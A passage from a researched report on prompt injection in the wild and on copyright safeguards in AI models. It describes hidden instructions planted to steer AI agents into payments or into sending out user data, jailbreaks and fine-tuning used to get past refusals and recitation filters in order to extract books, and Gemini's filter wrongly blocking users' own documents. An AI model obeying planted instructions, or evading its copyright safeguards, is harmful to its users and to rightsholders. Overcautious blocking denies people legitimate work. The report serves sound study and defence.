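| Protecting personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Many of these injections come from site owners who don't want AI systems taking their content. About 2,000 assert copyright restrictions, for instance by telling the model not to train on the page. Only 13 were attempts to steal information, mostly the system prompt. When Khodayari and colleagues tried injections on 13 models summarising web pages, the models complied at most 8 per cent of the time, and about 1 per cent or less when the page kept its original structure.

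Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after its own scan of the public web. It found pranks, attempts to win recommendations and a few crude attempts at theft or vandalism, but no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google doesn't give the starting number.

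Both searches began with well-known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier by avoiding that kind of language, so both searches would probably miss a similar attack. They also didn't cover private email, where a criminal after company data would probably start. The searches are good evidence that crude injections on the open web are rare and mostly harmless, but they provide little evidence about targeted attacks.

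More recent reports suggest that criminals are becoming interested in prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. On 22 October, Sublime Security saw a campaign of fake invoices for around $88,000, sent mainly to financial controllers. According to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026), the emails looked like ordinary invoice fraud to a person but also carried invisible instructions for any AI agent reading the inbox. The campaign shows that fraudsters are trying the method, but not that any agent obeyed the instructions.

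Injections can also come from a legitimate supplier. In December 2026 a developer noticed that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning error messages containing instructions for AI agents to hand over the user's login name, network address and other details, along with the agent's own instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending such prompts. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) found no sign that any agent had complied. A developer who had followed Microsoft's advice to exempt trusted sources from scanning might well have exempted a cloud provider.

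Providers publish very little data on blocked attacks. Microsoft says that indirect injection is among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities people report to it, but doesn't say how many attacks its filters stop. SmarterArticles reports that the security company Check Point's detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 per cent of all the prompts the company observed. A filter that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts would produce about that many detections even if there were no attacks. False alarms alone are less likely to explain the fivefold rise, unless Check Point changed its detector or its mix of customers.

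### When the agent can send, browse and buy

An injection in an assistant that only summarises and cannot send data out can distort the summary. If the assistant can send email, the same injection can make it send colleagues a phishing link from the user's real account. Microsoft points out that such an email would pass the usual checks for forged senders. If the assistant can run commands, one injected issue title can lead to thousands of unwanted downloads, as happened at Cline.

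In the example of the fake invoices for $88,000, suppose an agent ignores the hidden instruction 999 times out of 1,000. If the agent only summarises, the one failure produces a misleading summary, and the financial controller may still notice something odd before paying. If the agent can pay invoices itself, the one failure costs $88,000, an average of $88 per hostile email. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so the fraudster can still profit after 999 failures.

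Google expects attacks to grow because agents that can act reliably are more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper to produce. A better detector would change the figure of 999. Requiring a person to approve any payment above $1,000 would cut the average loss from $88 to at most $1, even with the same detector, as long as the agent can't split one large payment into many small ones and the person checks the invoice before approving it.

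## Experiments that extract copyrighted text from hosted models

Researchers who want to show that a hosted model has memorised a book first have to rule out coincidence. If a model outputs six words from a novel, it may have memorised them, or it may have produced a common phrase that the novelist also used. It is usually easy to tell whether a prompt injection worked, because researchers can check whether the agent took the injected action, such as sending a file.

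### Why researchers look for about 37 words

In the standard test, a researcher takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 (about 37 English words) and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50.

The length of a match matters because chance matches become rarer with every token. Suppose a model that has never seen a passage would get each next token right 80 per cent of the time. It would get ten tokens in a row right about one time in nine, but 50 in a row only about one time in 70,000.

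Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured the difference between memorisation and guessing on OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public. They used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in that data and 5,000 from entries dated after it ended. When the continuations were ten tokens long, the model completed 7.54 per cent of the passages it had trained on and an estimated 1.84 per cent of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been guessing. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the only "new" passage the model completed turned out to be in its training data.

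Even a long match isn't evidence of memorisation if the prompt supplies the text. A chatbot told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not it has seen it before. Cooper and colleagues also tried a published method that searches for a short prompt to produce a chosen sentence. On Llama 2 13B, it worked with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also with something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model's training. Researchers can catch such mistakes with a negative control, in which they run the same test on text the model can't have memorised and count any match as a false positive.

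If a long match passes these checks, the text almost certainly came from the model's weights, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains.

A model can memorise text that users will almost never see. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but someone who made 100,000 attempts at each passage could reliably extract only 12.3 per cent of the book word for word.

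Copyright filters can reasonably use a shorter minimum than the 50 tokens used to test for memorisation. Microsoft's limit for lyrics is 11 words, which is too short to prove memorisation, but a filter only has to detect a song's words in an answer, whatever the reason they appeared.

### Thirteen books and four hosted models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening from a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. If a model refused at first, they used a jailbreak.

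All of the 13 books except *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* were in copyright in the United States. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorised, according to an earlier study. As a negative control, they added a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and none of the models could continue it.

They scored each run by near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall:

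nv-recall = words in long, nearly exact passages / words in the whole book

A passage counts only if at least 100 of its words match the book in the same order. The software finds runs of words that match exactly, joins runs that are no more than two words apart, and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and discards any shorter than 100 words. Words inside the gaps don't count toward the length.

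Suppose a story has 1,000 words and a model's version contains four exact runs from it. The first two have 60 and 50 words, with one changed word between them, so the software joins them into a passage of 110. The third run has 45 words and starts eight changed words later. The second round of joining adds it to the passage, making 155. The last run has 90 words, but it is near the end of the story, too far from the others to join, so the software discards it. The nv-recall is 155 divided by 1,000, or 15.5 per cent, although the model reproduced 245 words exactly.

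The discarded run is more than twice as long as the usual 37-word minimum. A high nv-recall is therefore strong evidence of copying, but a low one doesn't rule out a good deal of it.

The best runs on the first Harry Potter book gave these results:

| Model | nv-recall | Jailbreak needed | Longest passage (words) | Cost of continuing the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes, after 258 attempts | 6,658 | $119.97 |
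| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, after 5,179 attempts | 821 | $1.37 |

*Harry Potter* was an exception, as most runs recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, and no model continued *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel. Claude produced more than 94 per cent of four books, two of them in copyright (*Harry Potter* and *1984*). Ahmed and colleagues favoured books that another model had memorised, so a typical novel is probably much harder to extract than the books they tested.

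A small percentage of a book can still be thousands of words. The 4.0 per cent of *Harry Potter* extracted from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, or roughly ten printed pages. The 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok 3 is about 3,700 words, because the book is much longer.

The providers' safeguards sometimes intervened. In early runs, Gemini stopped returning text and cited Google's rules on recitation, and Claude refused some requests. Ahmed and colleagues got past both by adjusting their requests. GPT-4.1 was harder to extract text from and never went beyond the first chapter in the main runs. But it sometimes refused a request and later accepted an identical one, and it returned more text when the researchers started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. Its 4.0 per cent result therefore understates how much it had memorised.

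Ahmed and colleagues decline to rank the models because they tuned the settings separately for each one to extract as much text as possible, and mostly report single runs. Claude's 95.8 per cent therefore doesn't show that it had memorised more than GPT-4.1, or that Anthropic's safeguards were worse in general. The sample of books was also small, partly because long runs on Claude often cost more than $100.

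The researchers also concede that most people don't use chatbots this way and that there are easier ways to pirate a book. That is a fair defence of Claude, which needed a jailbreak and about $120 to produce an imperfect copy of a children's novel, but it is less convincing for Gemini, which produced three-quarters of the book for $2.44 without a jailbreak.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their findings on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the warning. By 29 November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the Claude app. When the waiting period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released several newer models, and the 2025 results can't show how much text could be extracted from those.

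### Fine-tuning through a hosted service

Several providers let customers fine-tune hosted models on their own data, which can undo some of the training that makes a model refuse to copy copyrighted text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Javier Rando, Florian Tramèr, Cooper and others fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and got it to output passages of more than 50 tokens from *New York Times* articles.

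In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to expand a plot summary into a full passage in a named author's style. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through OpenAI's and Google's own services, and DeepSeek-V3.1 through another company's. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books they had kept out of the fine-tuning, and compared 100 answers per passage with the original book. They tested 81 books by 47 authors.

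Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row before fine-tuning, but that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by many other authors.

Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, whose copyright has expired, worked about as well as fine-tuning on copyrighted ones. This matters for indemnities because Microsoft's copyright commitment requires customers to have the rights to their fine-tuning data. Anyone may use Woolf's novels, so a publisher could meet that condition and still end up with a writing assistant that copies living novelists.

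The publisher might not notice the copying either. Of GPT-4o's copied passages longer than 20 words, 39.9 per cent came from a different part of the book than the one the prompt described. A user who asked for a new scene on a similar theme could therefore get text copied from elsewhere in the book.

An experiment with an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, suggests why fine-tuning has this effect. Before Meta trained it to follow instructions, the base model had coverage of up to 92 per cent. Instruction training cut coverage to between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent, and Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning then raised it to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. Instruction training seems to have made the memorised text harder to extract without removing it.

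A filter outside the model can still help after fine-tuning. Google's recitation check often blocked the fine-tuned Gemini, returning an empty answer with the book's title and the position of the match. It did so for at least ten books, including *Sapiens* and the novels *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. But the check also missed a lot, including a 182-word passage of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go* that Gemini produced in a single answer.

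### The dispute over "85 to 90 per cent"

In September 2026 Cooper published a detailed criticism of the coverage figures. Cooper is a joint lead author of the rival study by Ahmed and colleagues, led the Wikipedia experiment on short matches, and worked for Microsoft until December 2025. These ties are relevant, but the criticism mostly concerns the method and code that Liu and colleagues published, which anyone can check.

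Liu and colleagues count a word of a book as covered if it is in a run of at least five words that also appears in any of the model's answers. Cooper objects that five words is far below the usual minimum of 37. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could come from almost any novel. Collecting 100 answers per passage makes chance matches even more likely, because the answers total about 100 times the length of the book. If a phrase matches once, every occurrence of it in the book counts as covered.

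The published results support this objection. Cooper reports that in 24 of 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was 20 to 51 per cent but no copied passage was longer than 20 words. For Ottessa Moshfegh's *Eileen*, DeepSeek's coverage was 30.8 per cent, but its longest copied passage was 15 words. Passages that short would score zero under nv-recall.

Cooper also argues that the prompts may leak the text. The summary in each prompt was about half as long as the original passage and kept its events in order, often with the same names and distinctive words. Liu and colleagues removed any five-word run that appeared in both the prompt and the answer, but this doesn't catch words from the prompt that the model rearranged. In Cooper's invented example, the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a night-time trip to the marsh. A model that writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh"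 would match eight words of the imaginary book without having memorized any of them.

A negative control could show how much these problems matter. Liu and colleagues could have run the whole procedure on novels published after the models were trained, but they didn't. They did fine-tune models on made-up stories and described the result as "near-zero extraction", yet GPT-4o fine-tuned this way had 19.4 per cent coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper replies that Liu and colleagues can't treat 19.4 per cent as close to nothing in a control and as nearly a fifth of a book memorised in the main results. This is Cooper's most damaging point because it relies on the study's own figures.

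The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* doesn't cite Cooper's note, but it includes two checks that partly answer it.

One check compares books with answers that the models wrote for unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1 per cent, compared with 35.2 per cent in the main experiments when the models had trained on the same author and 48.5 per cent when they had trained on Murakami and were tested on other authors. Chance matches could account for about a quarter to a third of the main averages, but not all of them. The check can't detect leakage, because the prompts described a different book from the one being compared.

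In the other check, Liu and colleagues tested whether summaries that revealed more of a passage led to longer matches. They found almost no relationship across 73,170 pairings of a passage with a model. This is some evidence against leakage, but it isn't conclusive, because the average summary contained 57 per cent of the passage's names, so nearly every prompt gave the model some help. The check also measures the longest match for each passage, whereas the coverage figure adds up all the short ones.

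Cooper accepts that the longest passages are genuine, since a model couldn't plausibly reassemble hundreds of consecutive words from a summary. Cooper also thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorised text. Both sides therefore agree that fine-tuning can get round a model's copyright training, but they disagree about how much of each book comes out. Cooper has the stronger argument on that point, and the 85 to 90 per cent figure does not show how much of a book a customer could obtain.

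Cooper estimates that generating the answers for GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500 to $14,400, or roughly $140 to $180 a book. The output is a set of fragments, often out of order, and a person would need the original book both to write the summaries and to reassemble the text. This makes fine-tuning an impractical way to pirate a novel. Despite these costs, a company that fine-tunes a writing assistant for other reasons still faces some risk, because a single accidental copy of a long passage could cause trouble.

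### What ordinary requests produce

Most users never fine-tune a model or try a jailbreak, so Liu and colleagues' results before fine-tuning are a better guide to what those users will see. When asked to expand plot summaries, the ordinary GPT-4o wrote new prose that followed the plot. Its average coverage was 7.4 per cent, lower than the 11.1 per cent in the researchers' check for chance matches. They also report that all three of their models refused direct requests for long excerpts.

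Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of those three models, was also the one that continued *Harry Potter* for Ahmed and colleagues without a jailbreak. Training a model to refuse requests for an excerpt may therefore do little to stop a user who supplies the opening and asks for the rest.

*Beyond English* (2025) tested requests for popular song lyrics in English, French, Chinese and Korean. Many widely used models protected lyrics better in some languages than in others, and both the language of the song and the language of the prompt mattered. Microsoft's text filter works only in English, so it can't be relied on to catch Korean lyrics that a model fails to protect.

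Comparisons between models depend on what the tester counts as a copy. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark by Mueller and others that set the threshold at 160 characters, perhaps 25 to 30 words, and found very large differences in how models complied or refused. A passage of that length is too short to meet the usual standard for memorisation but still long enough to matter to a newspaper.

Copying can also happen without any memorisation, when the user supplies the protected text. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025) describes a benchmark for models that read both images and text. Models receive book excerpts, BBC and CNN articles, lyrics and code documentation, sometimes with a copyright notice, and are asked to perform tasks such as translating or paraphrasing the material. The benchmark also includes requests that copyright law generally allows, such as summarising a text or naming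 its author. Without these, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

These benchmarks provide little evidence about licensed code. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* uses software manuals and reference guides, which are mostly prose. GitHub's 2021 trial of Copilot is more direct evidence, despite its age.

The book experiments also don't measure Microsoft's protected material detection, because Ahmed and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's models through OpenAI, where Microsoft's filter doesn't run. Testers could measure the filter directly, without extracting anything from a model. They could give it known copies, lightly altered copies and original writing, then report its detection rate and false positive rate for each kind of work.

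## What court records and user reports show about copyright safeguards

Copyright lawsuits have produced evidence that few researchers could collect, including tens of millions of private ChatGPT conversations. But the lawyers who gathered it were trying to win, so a plaintiff can present only the prompts that produced a copy and leave out the failed attempts that a careful experimenter would report. A defendant gains by counting copies across conversations that mostly had nothing to do with the plaintiff's work, because this makes copying look rare.

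In the September 2026 filings in the *New York Times* case, redactions also hide much of what each side considers its strongest material, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

### Copies in ChatGPT conversations

In March 2026, the *Times* and OpenAI were still arguing over how the newspaper had obtained the copies of its articles shown in its complaint. OpenAI had blamed "deceptive prompts," according to The Verge's *OpenAI claims the Times cheated to get ChatGPT to regurgitate articles*. It asked the court to make the plaintiffs hand over the prompts and outputs behind the examples, and sought to question the consultant who had worked on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Without the prompts and the failed attempts, the examples show that GPT-4 could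 reproduce the articles but not how easily.

Ordinary users' conversations are better evidence of what customers encounter, because those users weren't preparing a lawsuit. OpenAI offered to search its records and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. The courts rejected that offer, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce the full sample of 20 million conversations (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

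OpenAI (2026) gives the results for books in its brief against the Authors Guild and a group of novelists, and the results for news in *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The court is handling the Authors Guild case together with the newspapers'.

| Works in dispute | Whose count | Conversations searched | Copies found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 books | OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 14 | 1 in 1.4 million |
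| 212 books | The authors' side | 108 million | 31 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| News articles | OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 24 | 1 in 830,000 |

OpenAI's expert found 14 copied book passages. Twelve had 32 words or fewer, and the longest had 122. The news plaintiffs' own experts found rates similar to OpenAI's or lower.

These figures are good evidence that an ordinary ChatGPT user rarely received a long copy of the plaintiffs' works. They don't give the rate for copyrighted text in general, because nobody counted copies of other works. They also don't give the rate among users who asked about a particular novel or article, which must be higher than the rate among all users. On a service this large, even a low rate can produce many copies. If a billion people each had one conversation, about 1,200 of them would get a copied passage from the news articles in dispute. The models in the case run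 from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, so the counts are weak evidence about OpenAI's current models.

OpenAI's expert also examined all 68 alleged copies of books and news that the two sides' experts had initially identified in 108 million conversations. PPC Land reports that in 63 of them, the expert thought the source would have been obvious to the user. In the other five, a user might have published someone else's words without realising it. The expert worked for OpenAI, and "obvious" is a matter of judgement, but the finding fits the view that most users who get a copy were looking for one.

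### The fight over the sample

The newspapers argue that OpenAI spoiled the sample. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say that OpenAI deleted or replaced about 10 per cent of the conversations they had selected, leaving too few in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages to answer a question. OpenAI also ran an AI redaction tool that made 19 billion redactions, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang called the result "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived a week before the deadline for gathering facts, but it still hid some of the newspapers' names and web addresses, which made copies harder to find.

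The replacements alone probably don't explain the low count. If the two million missing conversations had contained copies at ten times the rate of the rest, the total would rise from 24 to about 46, still only one conversation in 440,000. The effects of the redactions and the wider deletions are harder to estimate. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI destroyed billions of other conversations, including ones that users had deleted, and nobody can now check those.

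The missing web conversations also matter because OpenAI's filter compares answers with text from its training data. The filter probably wouldn't recognise a passage that ChatGPT copied from an article published last week.

### Did OpenAI's safeguards keep the count low?

OpenAI describes four safeguards against regurgitation. It removes repeated passages from the training data, adjusts training to discourage memorisation, trains the finished model to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filters the output. The output filter is a Bloom filter, which stores compact fingerprints of text sequences and can quickly check new sequences against them. It catches every exact sequence in its index, though it can occasionally flag one that isn't there. Comparing every answer with all the training data would be impractical, so OpenAI indexed only the sequences most prone to regurgitation in its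 internal tests. The filter's coverage therefore depends on how closely those tests matched what users ask.

OpenAI calls the four safeguards "highly effective" and cites the counts as proof. But copies would be rare even without safeguards, because most people never ask ChatGPT for a page of a novel. Comparing conversations from before and after the filter would be more informative. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million conversations from before it introduced the filter.

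The 108 million conversations counted in the paper are probably those 88 million plus the original sample of 20 million. If so, copies were already rare before the filter, and the filter would explain little of the low rate. The comparison is rough because the two sides may have counted copies differently.

Both sides also tried to make the models copy news articles. OpenAI's expert sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. When the same expert used adversarial prompts on 19 articles, the models reproduced an average of 2.3 per cent of each. The experts for the *Times* and two other newspaper and magazine groups used more than 250 million prompts. OpenAI says they obtained text from fewer than 2.6 per cent of the articles and, on average, less than 4.4 per cent of each of those articles.

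Those percentages make the copying sound smaller than it may be. The *Times* alone is suing over about six million articles, and 1 per cent of that would be 60,000. In the authors' case, an expert who sent over 5.3 million prompts got a 1,899-word passage from *A Game of Thrones*. That is about six printed pages, though OpenAI stresses that it is only 0.62 per cent of the book. However, the news experts used unreleased models and settings that ChatGPT users don't have, so their results are better evidence of what the models had memorised than of what ChatGPT's safeguards let through.

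On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the newspapers all asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The newspapers pressed their claims about output only against Microsoft, because they want the court to decide the sanctions motion before it considers OpenAI's output. PPC Land reported that the court had not set a date for argument.

### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, complained that OpenAI's models reproduced protected lyrics in response to simple prompts, according to CMS. Copying in response to simple prompts is much more worrying for a provider than copying that takes millions of attempts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on nine songs. It found infringement in both the model and its output, issued an injunction and left damages for later, as TechnoLlama's *Victory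 for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* explains.

The GEMA case shows that OpenAI's safeguards failed on requests an ordinary fan might make. GEMA picked the nine songs, so we can't infer from the case how many other songs' lyrics ChatGPT would have reproduced.

The court accepted that removing a song from a trained model may be difficult but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that output filters could help, along with licences or retraining. A filter would address only the part of the ruling that concerns output.

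The ruling isn't final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the appeal was still pending when the German music site laut.de published *KI-Urteil* (2026) on 31 July 2026. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the EU's Court of Justice may also settle some of the legal questions in a separate case from Hungary.

### The agreement over Claude's guardrails

Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 and asked for an injunction to keep their lyrics out of Claude's training and answers. Anthropic replied that it had always had guardrails and that any failure was a "bug", not a "feature" (TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*).

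The two sides settled part of this dispute in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which the judge signed on 2 January 2025. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails and apply them consistently to new models and products. It may change them as long as they don't become materially less effective. If the publishers find that the guardrails aren't blocking lyrics, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and either explain in writing how it will fix the problem or state that it won't. The publishers can also go back to the court.

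The agreement gives the publishers more leverage than most rightsholders have, but it provides almost no evidence about how well the guardrails work. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing, and the agreement doesn't describe the guardrails or set a maximum failure rate, so Anthropic could comply in full even if they had been weak from the start.

In their 2026 motion, Concord Music Group and the other publishers say that their investigators asked Claude for the lyrics to all 499 songs in the case and got exact or nearly exact copies of every one, and that Claude sometimes produced lyrics nobody had asked for. The publishers chose which songs to sue over, so the same rate may not hold for other songs. They also say Anthropic adopted its guardrails "after-the-fact", so many of the copies may predate the guardrails and not reflect how Claude behaves today.

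The publishers argue that a copy given to an investigator infringes as much as one given to a customer. That argument may be enough to win their claim over Anthropic's own copying, but the court at first dismissed their claim that Anthropic was responsible for copying by users, because they hadn't shown that any users had obtained lyrics (Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025)).

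On the publishers' second attempt, the court allowed their claim against Anthropic to proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's October 2025 note on the case. Anthropic said it hadn't known of any specific copying by users, but the court found the publishers' allegations about its guardrails sufficient. A provider that builds a copyright filter may therefore be creating evidence that it knew about the problem. It would be unfortunate if this discouraged providers from building filters, though having none is unlikely to look better in court.

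In April 2026 the publishers asked to drop all their claims about users' copying. The US District Court for the Northern District of California then moved the hearing on the remaining claims to 21 October in its *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026).

### Why *Bartz* and *Kadrey* leave output open

OpenAI relies heavily on two rulings from June 2025, which it calls the only ones on training language models with copyrighted books. Both courts found that the training in question was fair use, but neither had much copied output to consider.

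In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors did not allege that the model's output infringed their copyrights. Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion, so the question never reached a jury. The court in *Kadrey v. Meta* did consider output, but even prompts designed to extract training text got no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book from Meta's Llama models. Meta won mainly because the authors had too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Chambers and Partners' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) therefore predicts that market evidence will decide the next cases.

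The result in *Kadrey* depended on who sued. J.K. Rowling was not a plaintiff. If the court had seen the first Harry Potter novel extracted from a Llama model, it might have described Llama very differently.

The two rulings do not decide whether a provider can ever defend a copied passage as fair use, or how many copies a filter may miss before the provider is liable. The music publishers are arguing the first question, and quote sworn testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because doing so is against the law. Neither ruling would protect a provider whose model regularly output song lyrics.

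### Characters and melodies

Disney and Universal sued the image generator company Midjourney in June 2025. Their complaint placed pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions beside images that users could generate by asking for those characters. In September 2025, the two studios and Warner Bros. Discovery filed a similar suit against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI.

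Copyright can protect a character itself, so a new picture of Darth Vader riding a bicycle can infringe even if the studio never drew that scene. Text matching can't detect the infringement because the picture contains no words, and image matching can miss it because there may be no matching original.

A provider could block prompts that contain characters' names, but a user could describe Darth Vader's helmet and cape instead. The provider could also train a classifier to recognise him in finished images. This would catch more copies, but the classifier would have to distinguish him from other villains in black helmets.

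Music has the same problem, and a lyrics filter can't detect a melody. In July 2026 the Munich court largely sided with GEMA against Suno, an AI song generator, in a case over six hits including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". *KI-Urteil* reports that this ruling isn't final either.

### What the EU's code asks for

The European Union's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces protected training material. They also promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms and to give rightsholders a contact for complaints. The promises apply whether a company uses the model in its own product or supplies it to someone else.

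The code doesn't require a particular filter, a minimum match length or a detection rate. A company could argue that refusal training alone is proportionate, and a songwriter could not easily prove otherwise. The code also covers only material the model was trained on, so it doesn't apply to an article that an assistant has just fetched from the web.

### Blocked from their own documents

A stricter filter would satisfy more rightsholders but also block more people who are entitled to the text. Developers using Google's Gemini have already run into this problem with its recitation stop, which ends an answer when the output resembles an existing source.

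One user, Halas, describes in *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API* trying to use Gemini to translate text from Halas's own website. Gemini stopped and cited that website as the source. Halas asked on Google's developer forum how to prove ownership. The reply was that there was "no way to bypass the behavior", though Halas could try settings that would make Gemini's wording more varied, or resend the request.

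In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, Martin_Phee describes using Gemini to process about 24,000 PDFs from the US Food and Drug Administration's website before it began stopping its responses, although the prompt hadn't changed in a long time. Gemini cited a patent application that Martin_Phee wasn't using. A forum reply said the output might resemble copyrighted sources in the training data and again recommended more variety. That is poor advice for extracting text from official documents, where the wording has to be exact.

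The stops have continued with newer models. Daniel, whose legal assistant ran on a preview version of Gemini 3, reported a growing number of them on contracts, leases and court reports that users had uploaded. In one case, Gemini stopped after writing 347 tokens in response to a prompt of about 255,000. The response lacked a field that Daniel's software expected, so users saw a generic error instead of an explanation. In *Encountering the finishReason*, another developer had permission to use the documents and told the model so, but the stops continued.

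In Halas's case the filter may have worked as designed, because the text matched a page on the web. It erred because it has no way to check permission. Google could let customers register websites they own, much as the developer with permission suggested, but it would have to verify those claims, because otherwise anyone who wanted to copy a novel could claim to own it.

Forum posts like these show that wrongful blocking happens, but not how often, because developers rarely post when a filter doesn't block them. Martin_Phee gave the number of files processed but not the number that failed, so even that unusually detailed post doesn't provide a false positive rate. Google could calculate one from its records by sampling the blocked cases and asking the affected customers whether they had the right to use the text.
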